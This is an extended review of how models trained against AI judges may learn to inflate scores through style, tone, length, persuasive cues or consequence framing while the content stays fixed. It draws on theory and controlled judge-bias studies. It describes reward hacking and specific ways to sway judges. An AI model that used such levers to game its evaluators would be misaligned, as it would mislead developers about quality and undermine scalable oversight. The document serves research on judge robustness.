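# How easily models can be trained to sway AI judges without changing the substance of their answers

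## AI judges, training against them, and what fixed content means

An AI judge is a model that scores or compares the outputs of another model. Developers use AI judges to find out which of several systems answers best, and to train models, with the judge's score as the reward that training is meant to increase. Researchers call the model being trained the policy. AI judges spread because human graders are slow and expensive, and because many tasks, such as summarizing a long report, have no answer key that a program could check against.

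A judge's score is a proxy reward that stands in for the quality developers want. When the score rises without a matching rise in quality, researchers call it reward hacking. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) lists flattery, bragging and misleading the user among the behaviours that judges tend to overrate. In a narrower form of the problem that is harder to study, a policy might learn to raise the score purely by changing how it presents an answer, while the claims, reasoning and conclusion stay the same. Evidence on this is direct if the experimenters kept the substance of the answers fixed. Most of the evidence from training is indirect, meaning that the answers were free to change and someone checked their quality separately.

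### What a judge receives and returns

In pointwise scoring, the judge reads one output and returns a number. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a judge of mathematical proofs that lists the problems it finds, then gives a mark of 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omitted details, or 0 for a fatal flaw. OpenAI's *Graders*, the documentation for a service the company is retiring, describes a similar judge for general use, which returns a number within a set range and the reasoning steps behind it.

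In pairwise comparison, the judge reads two outputs and picks one. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reproduces an early prompt of this kind from the 2023 chat benchmark MT-Bench. The judge gets a user's question with two assistants' answers, writes a short comparison, and ends with A, B or a tie. The prompt also tells the judge to disregard the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names, which is a reasonable list of the biases people were already worried about.

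Rubric grading breaks the judgment into a list of weighted criteria, and the judge marks each as met or not met. In HealthBench, a medical benchmark from OpenAI, each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, as *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains. The score is the sum of the points for the criteria met, divided by the sum of the positive points and clipped to between 0 and 1. Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain offers 10 points for advising emergency care, 6 for asking about other symptoms and 4 for plain language, and takes off 8 for a wrong drug dose. An answer that advises emergency care in plain language but gets the dose wrong and doesn't ask about other symptoms earns 6 points out of 20, or 0.3. An ordinary check against an answer key is a rubric with one criterion, as *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out.

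In any of these formats, the judge may also receive a reference answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends providing one for factual tasks where the judge's own knowledge may be unreliable. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) starts from a 2025 finding that, without a reference, judges struggle to assess correctness on questions they could not have answered themselves.

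### The training loop

Training against a judge repeats one cycle many times. The policy samples answers to a batch of prompts, the judge scores them, and an update adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

In the simplest version, developers sample many answers, keep the good ones, and fine-tune the policy to imitate them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, prepared a control policy this way, using 2,000 of its own answers that a rule-based checker had marked correct. An AI judge can select the answers instead of a checker.

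Reinforcement learning also uses the bad answers, by making them less likely. When an AI judge provides the reward, the method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The term comes from Anthropic's 2022 work on Constitutional AI, in which a model compared pairs of answers using written principles, and its judgments replaced those of human raters.

Many recent experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt. The policy, which is the model being trained, writes, say, eight answers, and the judge scores each one. The training program subtracts the group's average from every score and divides by the spread of the scores. It then makes answers above the average more likely and answers below it less likely. If the judge accepts only one of the eight, that answer gets seven times as large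 a push as each accepted answer would if seven had passed. If all eight score the same, the scores give no push. Only differences within the group count, so when eight answers share the same reasoning and differ in tone, the policy can learn only about tone from their scores.

Developers can add a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from the starting model. The training program compares the probabilities that the policy and a frozen copy of the starting model give to the same text, and heavily penalizes text that the starting model would hardly ever have written. But the penalty depends on how far the policy moves, not on whether its answers improve, so a somewhat more assured tone would probably incur only a small penalty. Lambert notes that many setups for training reasoning models now turn the penalty off. Lyu, Zhao and Qin trained without it, as did Wang (2026) in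 *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, a study of small policies that learn to fool frozen judges.

The training loop can only strengthen what the policy already does occasionally. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* says that this kind of training cannot improve a model at a task where its success rate is zero. The same limit applies to tricks. Lyu and colleagues looked for 14 known families of degenerate answers, such as a lone symbol in place of a solution, and found 19 cases in 174,760 samples from their untrained policy. But length, layout and tone vary between almost any two samples, so a policy hardly has to search for them.

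### Content and presentation

An output's content is its claims, reasoning steps, evidence and final answer. Presentation is everything else, including length, layout, tone, expressed confidence, and any statements about the output itself. The score gain at fixed content is how much a judge's score rises when only the presentation changes.

Take a short proof that two odd numbers add up to an even number:

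> Let the numbers be 2a + 1 and 2b + 1, with a and b integers. Their sum is 2(a + b + 1), and a + b + 1 is an integer, so the sum is even.

A long version of a terse proof might put the same steps under headings, announce each step before taking it, and repeat the conclusion at the end. Another version might keep the terse text and add a closing sentence declaring the argument complete and rigorous. The mathematics is the same in all of them, so a judge of mathematical correctness should give them the same mark. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), which describes a toolkit for stress-testing judges, requires that a paraphrase or a pure change of format leave the score unchanged.

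It is easy to break the condition by accident. Deleting the clause noting that a + b + 1 is an integer makes the proof a little terser, and most mathematicians would let it pass. But this removes a reasoning step, so the content has changed, and a judge that gives 0.5 for the omitted detail on the scale of Shao and colleagues is following its instructions. The content also changes if the long version explains why every odd number has the form 2a + 1. The harness has a length test whose expanded version keeps the facts but adds explanation, so a higher score for that version need not be a bias. Length is probably the hardest feature of presentation to separate from content.

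The strictest way to keep content fixed is to leave the answer unchanged and alter only the text around it. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) does this in four of its seven bias tests, which add a note before or after an answer whose body stays bit-for-bit identical. A fifth test inserts citation markers into otherwise unchanged prose. This controls content less strictly, because a citation suggests evidence, and evidence is part of the content. The last two tests reword the answer itself, so six graduate students compared 500 pairs of original and altered answers and rated whether the facts had stayed the same.

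Expressed confidence is also hard to separate from content. Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, used a language model to rewrite 504 conference papers in a more confident and a less confident style, under rules against changing the scope, evidence or meaning of any claim. AI reviewers consistently favoured the confident versions. This is direct evidence that style can sway AI judges, although the study didn't train a model to do so. The less confident versions scored 0.895 on an automated measure of factual consistency with the original, where 1 is the top score. The figure rose to 0.935 when the experimenters removed words expressing doubt or certainty, so the measure had counted some of the hedging as a change in the facts. That is defensible, because "the drug may lower blood pressure" and "the drug lowers blood pressure" are different claims.

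### Presentation that helps the reader

Some changes in presentation make an answer better for the reader. A well-ordered explanation is easier to check, and an honest statement of confidence helps the reader decide when to consult other sources. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions together with an AI system, cites earlier work in which information about uncertainty led to better decisions. In its own data, explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question raised appropriate switching between answers by 12%.

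Other studies of human readers are less encouraging. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants got 37.0% of the answers right on their own and 48.8% after seeing the AI's prediction and then its explanation. Adding the explanation made them more confident but not more accurate. *It Matters How You Say It* (2026) compared several rhetorical patterns for giving advice. Confidence rose under every pattern, including those that did not improve accuracy, and the pattern people liked best produced no reliable gain in accuracy. Explanations can therefore seem useful when they are not, and there is no obvious reason why an AI judge should be better than people at recognizing this.

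Judge bias is a systematic tendency to reward a feature that does not make the answer better, so measuring a score gain at fixed content is not enough to show bias. A statement of 60% confidence counts as presentation under the definition above, but if the model is right about 60% of the time when it gives that figure, a judge that rewards the statement may be scoring correctly. Rewarding the same assured closing line under every answer, right or wrong, is a bias because the line carries no information.

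Rubrics complicate this further because they can explicitly reward presentation. Lambert prints a rubric for a request about museum exhibits, and at least four of its ten criteria concern presentation, such as clear organisation, engaging language and consistent formatting. A policy that learns to satisfy those criteria is doing what its developers asked for. It becomes a concern if better formatting also raises the marks for the historical facts.

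### Three questions that often get merged

Judge bias is the easiest thing to test because it needs no model training. Researchers have many times shown a judge the same answer presented in two ways and compared the scores. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) summarises the usual findings for pairwise judges: they are sensitive to the order of the answers, reward length unless it is controlled for, and favour their own outputs.

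A list of a judge's flaws is not enough to tell whether a policy will learn to exploit them. Lyu and colleagues cite a case in which a small judge accepted many worthless answers in tests, yet the policy trained against it never exploited this, while a more accurate judge built from the same model did get exploited. Their explanation is that the judge must reward a flawed kind of answer and the policy must produce such answers often enough to collect the reward. Policies do learn to exploit judges under some conditions. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies reached very high scores from the small judges used to train them, while a stronger reference judge kept out of training gave them lower and lower scores.

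Training studies seldom test whether a policy can learn to sway a judge without changing the content of its answers. Wang trained a policy of half a billion parameters on school mathematics, with a judge of three billion parameters from the same model family. Over 150 training steps, the share of test answers that the judge accepted rose from 0.57 to 0.91, while the share that were correct fell from 0.33 to 0.25. This is clearly reward hacking, but the evidence on fixed content is indirect because the answers themselves had changed, and many of those that fooled the judge were fluent solutions with a wrong result. The experiments of Lyu and colleagues are even further from a test of fixed content, since their degenerate answers contain no solution at all. Neither study can show how much of the score gain would have remained if the policy could have changed only its presentation.

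### Why scalable oversight depends on the answers

Scalable oversight means supervising models whose work the supervisor cannot fully check, and AI judges are central to it. Kenton and colleagues expect that developers may use a model of the previous generation to judge the next one during training, and they modelled this by having Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judge a policy of the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash class. The policy started slightly worse than the judge at mathematics but soon surpassed it. They chose mathematics because an answer key let them measure the damage from training against the judge, and they kept the key out of that training. The future tasks they have in mind, such as open-ended research or summaries of very long documents, have no answer key.

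In such tasks, the answers to the three questions have different consequences. If judges are biased but policies do not learn to exploit the bias, evaluations are somewhat unfair but training is mostly unharmed. If policies learn to win with worse answers, experts who check a sample have a fair chance of noticing. A policy that gains score at fixed content is harder to catch, because no individual answer has become worse and an accuracy check finds nothing wrong. Developers then mistake the higher score for progress. The policy will also write the same way when its answers are wrong. A style that raises the judge's score for a sound proof may also raise it for a flawed one, and a judge weaker than the policy will have trouble finding the flaw.

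Developers also cannot simply stop training before this happens and keep the most accurate saved version of the policy. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers cannot easily tell which version that is without an answer key to test each one against.

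## Theory: why training favours whatever the judge overvalues

A simple model of a judge's errors explains much of the worry about training against one. It splits the score of an answer into three parts:

> score = quality + bias + noise

Quality is the mark a perfect grader would give. Bias is the number of points the judge consistently adds or takes off in error, such as a bonus for an assured tone. Noise is the remaining error, which follows no pattern. If two answers have the same content and serve the reader equally well, their quality is equal, so any gap between their scores comes from bias or noise.

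It is hard to tell from a single comparison whether a judge's preference reflects bias or noise. Suppose a judge adds half a point for an assured tone, and each score also has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of one point. The judge would prefer an assured answer to a plain one of equal quality about 64% of the time. Averaged over 100 such comparisons, the noise in the score gap shrinks to about 0.14 points, while the half-point bonus stays the same. Training runs involve many thousands of comparisons, so the noise mostly averages out and the model learns the judge's bias.

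The bias often comes from the judge's training. A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, and Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many different reward functions can explain the same choices. If people picked the longer answer mostly because it was more complete, their choices fit both a judge that rewards completeness and one that rewards length. Developers can't tell which one they have built by collecting more data of the same kind.

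### What the optimum looks like

Because the score is only a proxy, Lambert argues, optimization against it needs some restraint. With the KL penalty, developers maximize the average score minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting policy. A large β makes moving expensive. For any judge, this trade-off has an exact solution, which Lamparth and colleagues use as the basis of their analysis:

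> trained probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × exp(score/β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the right-hand side still has to be rescaled to make the probabilities for each prompt add up to one. For any policy, the training objective equals a constant minus β times its KL divergence from the policy in the formula. This divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the policy in the formula is the only one that maximises the objective.

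Now take two answers to the same prompt with equal quality, one of them in a style that earns a bonus of b points. Leave out the noise. Dividing one probability by the other cancels the quality and the rescaling:

> trained odds of the favoured style = starting odds × exp(b/β)

Taking logarithms shows that the bonus raises the log-odds of the favoured style by b/β, whether the pair of answers is good or bad.

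Suppose the starting policy uses the favoured style 10% of the time, odds of 1 to 9, or 0.11. With a one-point bonus and β = 0.5, training multiplies the odds by exp(2), about 7.4. This raises them to 0.82, a share of about 45%. At β = 0.2 the multiplier is exp(5), about 148, and the share rises to about 94%. The table adds a weaker and a stronger case, and a style that starts out much rarer.

| β | Odds multiplied by | Share if it starts at 10% | Share if it starts at 1% |
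|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 23% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 45% | 7% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 94% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | over 99.9% | 99.6% |

Only the ratio of b to β matters, so a small bonus can have a large effect when the penalty is weak. Lamparth and colleagues set β to 0.02 in a training run of their own. At that value, a bonus of 0.1 points moves the optimum as far as a bonus of 1 point does at β = 0.2. Without the penalty, the optimum puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answers. Even a tiny bonus then determines which of two equally good answers the optimum favours, and only the end of the training run limits how far the policy moves towards that optimum.

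The formula also shows which properties of a judge matter. If a judge adds two points to every answer to a prompt, nothing changes. If it doubles all its scores, the effect is the same as halving β. Lamparth and colleagues draw the consequence that two judges can agree on the ranking of every pair of answers and still produce different policies. A test that counts how often a judge picks the better answer therefore can't reveal how hard the judge will push on style. (They also prove that checks on a fixed set of answers can miss a bias that has shifted to another feature.)

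GRPO divides the scores by their spread within the group, which changes how much the size of the bonus matters. If eight answers have equal content, some use the favoured style, and the judge is free of noise, the bonus is the only source of spread. Dividing by the spread then cancels the bonus's size, so a bonus of 0.01 pushes the policy as hard as a bonus of 1. In practice, judges are noisy and answers differ in content, so the bonus's effect depends on its size relative to this other variation. But on prompts where the policy's answers are all about equally good, or equally bad, GRPO will amplify a small bias that would be negligible elsewhere.

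### Selecting the best of n answers

A judge can favour a style without any reinforcement learning. In best-of-n selection, the policy writes n answers and the judge picks the one with the highest score. If the judge's scores have no noise and all the answers have equal content, the favoured style wins whenever it appears at least once, and the size of its bonus again makes no difference. If the policy uses the style 10% of the time, its chance of winning is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, or about 34% for four samples and 81% for 16.

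If developers then fine-tune the policy on the selected answers, and it imitates them faithfully, it will use the style 81% of the time. A second round of selection and imitation would raise that share to nearly 100%.

Noise weakens this effect, but it also inflates the winning score. Suppose an unbiased judge scores 16 answers of identical quality, with noise that has a standard deviation of one point. The winner's score will on average be about 1.8 points above its true quality, purely because selection favours answers whose scores were raised by random error. A developer who looks only at the winning scores would mistake this for an improvement in quality.

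The classic measurements of this kind come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They used a reward model with six billion parameters, which they called the gold model, as a stand-in for human judgment. They trained smaller proxy models on its choices, then optimized policies against the proxies by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning. The proxy and gold scores rose together at first, but with enough optimization the gold score peaked and fell while the proxy score kept rising.

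The gold score followed d(α − γd) for best-of-n and d(α − γ log d) for reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. In both formulas, α describes the early gain and γ describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. Larger proxy models allowed more optimization before the gold score declined. Adding a KL penalty did not noticeably raise the gold score reached at a given d, so the penalty worked much like stopping early.

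This is only indirect evidence about presentation, because the substance of the answers could change as well as their style. It supports the idea that optimization eventually exploits a proxy's errors, but it can't show how much of the late rise in the proxy's score came from style.

### Styles that spread without a bonus

A style can also become more common when the judge has no bias towards it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe how any measurable trait of a policy's answers changes in one training step. If the trait depends only on the text, the change in its average level equals the covariance between the trait and the factor by which the step multiplies each answer's probability. This is a case of the Price equation, which biologists use for traits under natural selection. So a trait spreads if it tends to occur in answers that training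 makes more likely, whatever the reason for their success.

They first checked this on a toy policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, where they could compute everything exactly. The reward depended on a hidden quality variable and never on the trait, but the trait still rose when it was positively correlated with quality and fell when the correlation was negative.

The second test used a language model with half a billion parameters, which answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included a suggested answer from another person, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the trained model followed nearly every wrong suggestion in the test. The questions had four options, so following a suggestion that was right half the time had earned more reward on average than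 guessing at random.

The experiment had no AI judge, and the habit it measured changes the final answer, so it isn't direct evidence about cases where the content stays fixed. But presentation could spread in the same way. Suppose a policy tends to use headings when it has a clear plan, so that its sound proofs have more headings than its flawed ones. A fair judge would reward the sound proofs. At the exact optimum, two versions of the same proof would keep their starting odds, because the judge gives no bonus for headings. But a neural network uses the same weights for all its answers, so an update that makes headings more common in sound proofs may well make them more common in flawed ones too. A rise in some style during training is therefore weak evidence that the judge overvalues it.

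### Varied training and general strategies

Most large training runs mix many kinds of task, often with different judges. This probably weakens the effect of a bias that only one judge has, but many tasks will still reinforce a habit that raises scores under most judges.

Van der Weij and colleagues formalise this in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), an Apollo Research paper with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. Their main example is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what will score well and does it.

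An earlier blog post, *Physics of RL*, illustrates this with a toy model. In each training environment, the policy either reasons about the grading process, which is called reward-seeking, or uses a local skill that works in that environment. Its expected reward is the average of what the two approaches earn, weighted by how often it uses each. At the start, reward-seeking is rare. If it helps a little in every environment and carries over between them, each new environment reinforces it further, while local skills have to be learned separately. Reward-seeking becomes dominant once there are enough environments, and more are needed if it is rarer at the start.

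The post calls several of its own assumptions unrealistic. One is that getting better at a task by ordinary means does not improve the policy's skill at the same task when it reasons about the grader. One commenter objected that the post's model ignores how hard a skill is to learn, and another reader pointed out that arithmetic also carries over well between tasks and is not reward-seeking. The second objection seems to me more important here, because varied training should favour general competence as well as general tricks, and the argument alone doesn't show which will gain more.

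Evidence from real models is mixed so far. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by Apollo Research and OpenAI, starts from the hypothesis that reward-seeking comes mainly from reinforcement learning on outcomes, because tracking the grader earns more reward under almost any reward function. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the study's effect on the open model Olmo 3 but did not find it.

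A policy can learn a general strategy without reasoning about its judge. An assured tone, for example, can accompany an answer about chemistry, tax law or poetry, so the habit could plausibly transfer between subjects. This is an extrapolation from the theory, because presentation isn't tested separately in any of these models.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula for the optimum describes where training would end up with unlimited time and a perfectly flexible policy. It multiplies starting probabilities, so a style that starts at zero stays at zero, as Soubki and colleagues also saw in their toy policy. In practice, rare styles are also hard to reinforce, because the policy learns about a style only from groups in which some answers use it and others don't. With eight answers per prompt, about 57% of groups are mixed in this way for a style used 10% of the time, but only about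 8% for a style used 1% of the time. Lyu and colleagues combine this sampling rate with the judge's errors into an "exposure score".

How fast a style spreads also depends on how common it already is. In the simplest case, without GRPO's rescaling, a style's growth in one step is proportional to b × p(1 − p), where p is its current share. Growth from 10% is about nine times as fast as from 1%, and growth from 50% is about 25 times as fast. A style can therefore stay rare for a long time and then quickly become dominant. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls the way early advantages compound "rich-get-richer dynamics". Two policies trained for the same number of steps against the same judge could end up with quite different styles because one started with slightly more of the favoured style.

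On easy problems, better content may be an easier way to raise the score. On hard ones, the formula suggests that style has a large advantage, because the starting policy already uses the favoured style far more often than it finds a correct solution. Take a problem that the policy solves once in 1,000 attempts, and suppose that a correct solution and the favoured style each add one point to the reward. At β = 0.2, the style goes from 10% to 94% of answers, while correct solutions go from 0.1% to about 13%. However, the formula treats each prompt separately, and real training can teach skills on easier problems that make the hard ones solvable, so the 13% should not be read as a forecast.

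The damage also depends on how the judge combines style and correctness. If it adds a bonus for style to the points for correctness, the two don't compete. Once nearly every answer has the favoured style, the remaining differences in score come from content and noise. A judge that only accepts or rejects can do more damage. Suppose the starting policy is right 20% of the time and, independently, uses the favoured style 10% of the time, and the judge accepts any answer that is correct or written in that style. At β = 0.2, the optimal policy is right about 70% of the time, compared with about 97% under the additive judge. Lowering β further barely helps, because a wrong answer in the favoured style already gets the maximum score.

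## Controlled comparisons: one answer, several presentations

The theory assumes that the judge gives a bonus for some style. Controlled comparisons can test directly whether real judges do this, without any training, as long as the content stays fixed.

### Persuasive cues added to wrong solutions

Mathematics suits this kind of test because rhetoric cannot make a calculation more correct. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) took up to 100 questions from each of six mathematics benchmarks and had a language model write solutions with deliberate errors. A judge then scored each solution's correctness from 0 to 5, with and without a persuasive cue.

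The researchers tried seven kinds of cue. Flattery, pity and reciprocity (asking for a fair return on effort) appeal to the judge's feelings. Authority cues cite an expert, identity cues appeal to the judge's own values, majority cues claim wide agreement, and consistency cues suggest that the judge has approved similar work before.

The main results cover four judges, all released before 2025: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and two sizes of Qwen 2.5. With six benchmarks, this gives 24 conditions for each cue.

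| Kind of cue | Conditions with a higher score (of 24) | Average change where the score rose | Average change over all 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | 23 | +2.34% | +2.2% |
| Consistency | 22 | +3.55% | +3.2% |
| Identity | 20 | +2.33% | +1.8% |
| Authority | 18 | +2.49% | +1.5% |
| Flattery | 16 | +1.21% | +0.4% |
| Majority | 11 | +1.41% | −0.7% |
| Pity | 7 | +0.89% | −1.0% |

Hwang and colleagues average only the conditions in which the score rose. The last column averages their published figures over all 24 conditions, and by that measure appeals to majority and pity lower the score. GPT-4o gave solutions lower scores for claiming majority support on all six benchmarks, by as much as 6.5%. Training a policy against GPT-4o would tend to discourage such claims.

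Most of the effects were small. The largest was an 8.0% rise in GPT-3.5 Turbo's average on one benchmark, from 3.88 to 4.19, and the typical gain from reciprocity was less than a tenth of a point. The judges were also generous to wrong solutions without any cue, giving them averages between 2.58 and 4.40 out of 5, depending on the judge and benchmark. A solution with a single slip may deserve partial credit, but these baseline scores leave little doubt that the cues were not the judges' main problem.

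Larger judges were not reliably harder to persuade. Among 14 judges, Llama 3.1 70B was swayed more often than Llama 3.1 8B, and GPT-4o more often than GPT-4o mini.

The smaller Qwen judge also compared pairs of solutions to 100 questions, with each pair shown in both orders. One set of solutions won 36% of the comparisons, and 42% after the experimenters added the consistency cue to it. The other set's share of wins barely changed, from 41% to 40.5%, so the cue mostly turned ties into wins. A small bonus for the cue would have this effect, because it would matter most when the judge otherwise rated the two solutions about equally.

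### Layout and length

Headings and bullet points are much more common in chatbots' answers than flattery. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested their effect on AI judges separately from content. For each of 50 questions, a language model wrote the same answer in plain prose and in markdown, which chatbots use for headings, lists and bold type. Five judges compared the two versions in both orders and could declare a tie.

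The layout score in the table is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose, so +1 means the judge always chose markdown. The length score works the same way for longer and shorter answers. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 date from 2024, and the other judges from 2025.

| Judge | Markdown over prose | Longer over shorter | Chose the complete answer over a truncated one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | 100% |
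| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | 88% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | 96% |

For the length test, a model expanded answers of about 64 words to about 178, elaborating without adding facts. Length was only loosely controlled. In 16 of the 50 pairs the expanded version was shorter than the original, so Soumik scored the verdicts by which answer was actually longer. The last column comes from a separate set of 25 full answers, each cut to about 40% of its length. These cuts removed content, and all five judges usually favoured the full answer. The three judges with positive length scores can evidently distinguish complete answers from incomplete ones, but they also reward extra text that adds little.

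Newer judges penalize at least some kinds of extra text. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) padded answers with redundant phrases and showed them to five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Padding the better of two answers cut its share of the verdicts by 10 to 19 percentage points. Padding the worse answer changed little, but the judges already rejected that answer at least 94% of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older judge in the same experiment, rewarded padding on either answer.

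*Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports almost no length bias, with values below 0.011 for each of 21 judges on MT-Bench. Its authors warn against generalising because they used only one rubric and one measure of length difference.

Two differences between the studies could explain their conflicting results. Soumik's longer answers added detail, while those of Lukassen and colleagues repeated themselves. Soumik's basic prompt also requested only a verdict with reasons, whereas Lukassen and colleagues told their judges to ignore length. The effect of extra text therefore varies, and a policy can't learn one rule about length that works on every judge. But a policy can learn from a penalty as easily as from a bonus, and training against the 2026 judges would probably favour leaner answers. Readers would benefit if the missing text was only padding.

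*Turning Bias into Bugs* (Yang, Hooi and colleagues, 2026) found that style edits that preserved an answer's meaning raised its score by 1 to 2 points on a nine-point scale. The judges in this study also had different weaknesses.

### Telling the judge what its verdict will cause

Information outside the answer can also affect a judge's verdict. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) assembled a fixed set of 1,520 responses. The set included safe, subtly harmful or misleading, and openly harmful responses, as well as refusals. Three open-weight judges from 2024–25 labelled each response safe or unsafe under four conditions, for a total of 18,240 judgments.

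In the neutral condition, the judge's instructions did not mention consequences. In the others, they stated that the judged model would be retrained if it scored low, that it would be permanently shut down if it scored low, or that it would be widely deployed if it scored high.

All three consequences made the judges more lenient on average. On the two safety benchmarks, the share of responses labelled unsafe fell by 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the judge and the consequence. The largest drop for any one type of response, from 33.1% to 23.3%, occurred when a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 that had been told about deployment judged subtly harmful responses. Gupta and colleagues had expected the prospect of deployment to make judges stricter.

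The pattern is less uniform than these averages suggest. The detailed tables for the safety benchmarks cover 72 combinations of judge, consequence, benchmark and response type. Verdicts became more lenient in 46 of them, became stricter in 16, and stayed the same in 10. The paper's summary counts 58 as lenient or unchanged, two more than the tables show. Its significance test counts unchanged verdicts as lenient and assumes the 72 results are independent, even though the three consequences share one neutral baseline. The evidence for leniency is therefore weaker than the reported p-value of less than 0.001 implies.

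Greater leniency sometimes corrected mistakes. In the neutral condition, Qwen 2.5 72B wrongly labelled 10% of the safe responses on one benchmark as unsafe. Mentioning consequences reduced this to 7.3%.

The experiment shows that judges are sensitive to consequences, but not that a policy can exploit this, because the judged model did not write the judge's instructions. A policy could try mentioning consequences in its own answer, but Gupta and colleagues did not test whether judges would react to that. If they did, their explanations might not reveal it, since a keyword search of DeepSeek-R1's visible reasoning in 4,560 judgments found no mention of the consequences.

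### Bias compared with ordinary noise

The size of a bias means little unless we know how much a judge's marks usually vary. Popov (2026) measured both in *Same Text, Different Filename*. Three current judges marked the writing quality of four documents from 0 to 10. Popov presented each document under six filenames: a neutral one, two with a person's name and three with the name of an AI model. Popov repeated every combination of judge, document and filename 152 times, collecting 10,944 marks.

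For a given document and filename, 95% of GPT-6.1 Sol's marks fell within about 0.3 points of their average. The marks of Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon mostly stayed within about half a point of theirs, although Sonnet's ranged up to 0.7 points above the average. Naming an AI model in the filename, instead of using a neutral name or the author's name, lowered Sol's average mark by 0.09 points and Argon's by 0.20, but raised Sonnet's by 0.12.

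These shifts are roughly 0.4 to 0.8 standard deviations of a single mark, about as large relative to the noise as the half-point bonus in the earlier worked example.

The effects within single documents were often larger. The filename moved Sonnet's average mark for one document by as much as 0.85 points, while its highest and lowest document averages were only 1.9 points apart. Sonnet marked one document 0.75 points higher under its own family's name than under its rivals' names, but marked another 0.56 points lower. A policy could therefore exploit a bias that averages out to nearly nothing if it learned which label raises the mark for which kind of document. This result is tentative because the experiment used only four documents, but Popov again found label effects that depended on the document in a second experiment with 90 texts written by language models.

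Lukassen and colleagues separated bias from noise in pairwise verdicts. They sent every original prompt to the judges twice, counted how often the verdict changed, and subtracted this from the changes that followed an edit. The 2026 judges repeated at least 90% of their verdicts. After the subtraction, rewriting one of the answers in an emotional tone changed 29 to 38 verdicts in 100, and adding an invented citation to the better answer changed 26 to 35. Swapping the order of the answers changed only 1 to 6, as did claiming that most people preferred the worse one. With the emotional tone and the invented citation, the judges mostly turned against the edited answer, so a model trained on their verdicts would raise its score by avoiding both.

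Counting changed verdicts misses part of the effect. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. With some kinds of edit, the median model kept its verdict but its probability shifted by more than 0.10 on 19 to 24% of the prompts. Repeating the same prompt shifted it by 0.003. If developers used that probability as the reward, training would respond to these shifts even when the verdict stayed the same.

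### Presentation that really improves the answer

A judge may be right to prefer one presentation to another, and only some of these designs rule out that possibility. The persuasion experiment does so convincingly, because the judges had to mark correctness and the solutions were wrong with or without the cue. The experiments with filenames and consequences also rule it out. Popov's judges had the full text, so they did not need to guess its quality from the author's name, as they might with an unseen document.

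It is harder to tell whether a preference for layout is a bias. Soumik found that judges preferred markdown most strongly in mathematics and factual questions and least in creative writing, where Claude Sonnet 4 had no preference. This is roughly what we would expect if headings and lists helped the reader. To check, two people read 30 of the pairs and chose markdown 57% of the time. Four of the five judges chose it 73 to 97% of the time, and GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, close to the human figure.

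A bias is plausible here, but the comparison with two readers doesn't establish one, although Soumik takes the gap as proof. One of the readers was Soumik, and the two agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs. The percentages also measure how consistently someone prefers markdown, not how much better they think it is. If markdown were slightly better every time, a very precise judge would always choose it, while people with less steady judgment might choose it 57% of the time.

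Outside controlled experiments, length is similarly hard to separate from quality. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of votes in a French chatbot arena, notes that a longer answer may be more complete, so correcting for length can remove real information about quality. Soumik's tests with truncated answers show that judges notice completeness, but they can't rule out that the expanded answers were more helpful than the originals.

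The large effects of emotional tone and citations call for even more caution. Lukassen and colleagues point out that their rewrites may have made answers less clear as well as more emotional. Some rewrites turned nearly every judge against the answer and others turned almost none, so some may have damaged the answer itself. The citations were invented and sometimes implausible, so the judges may have been right to distrust them.

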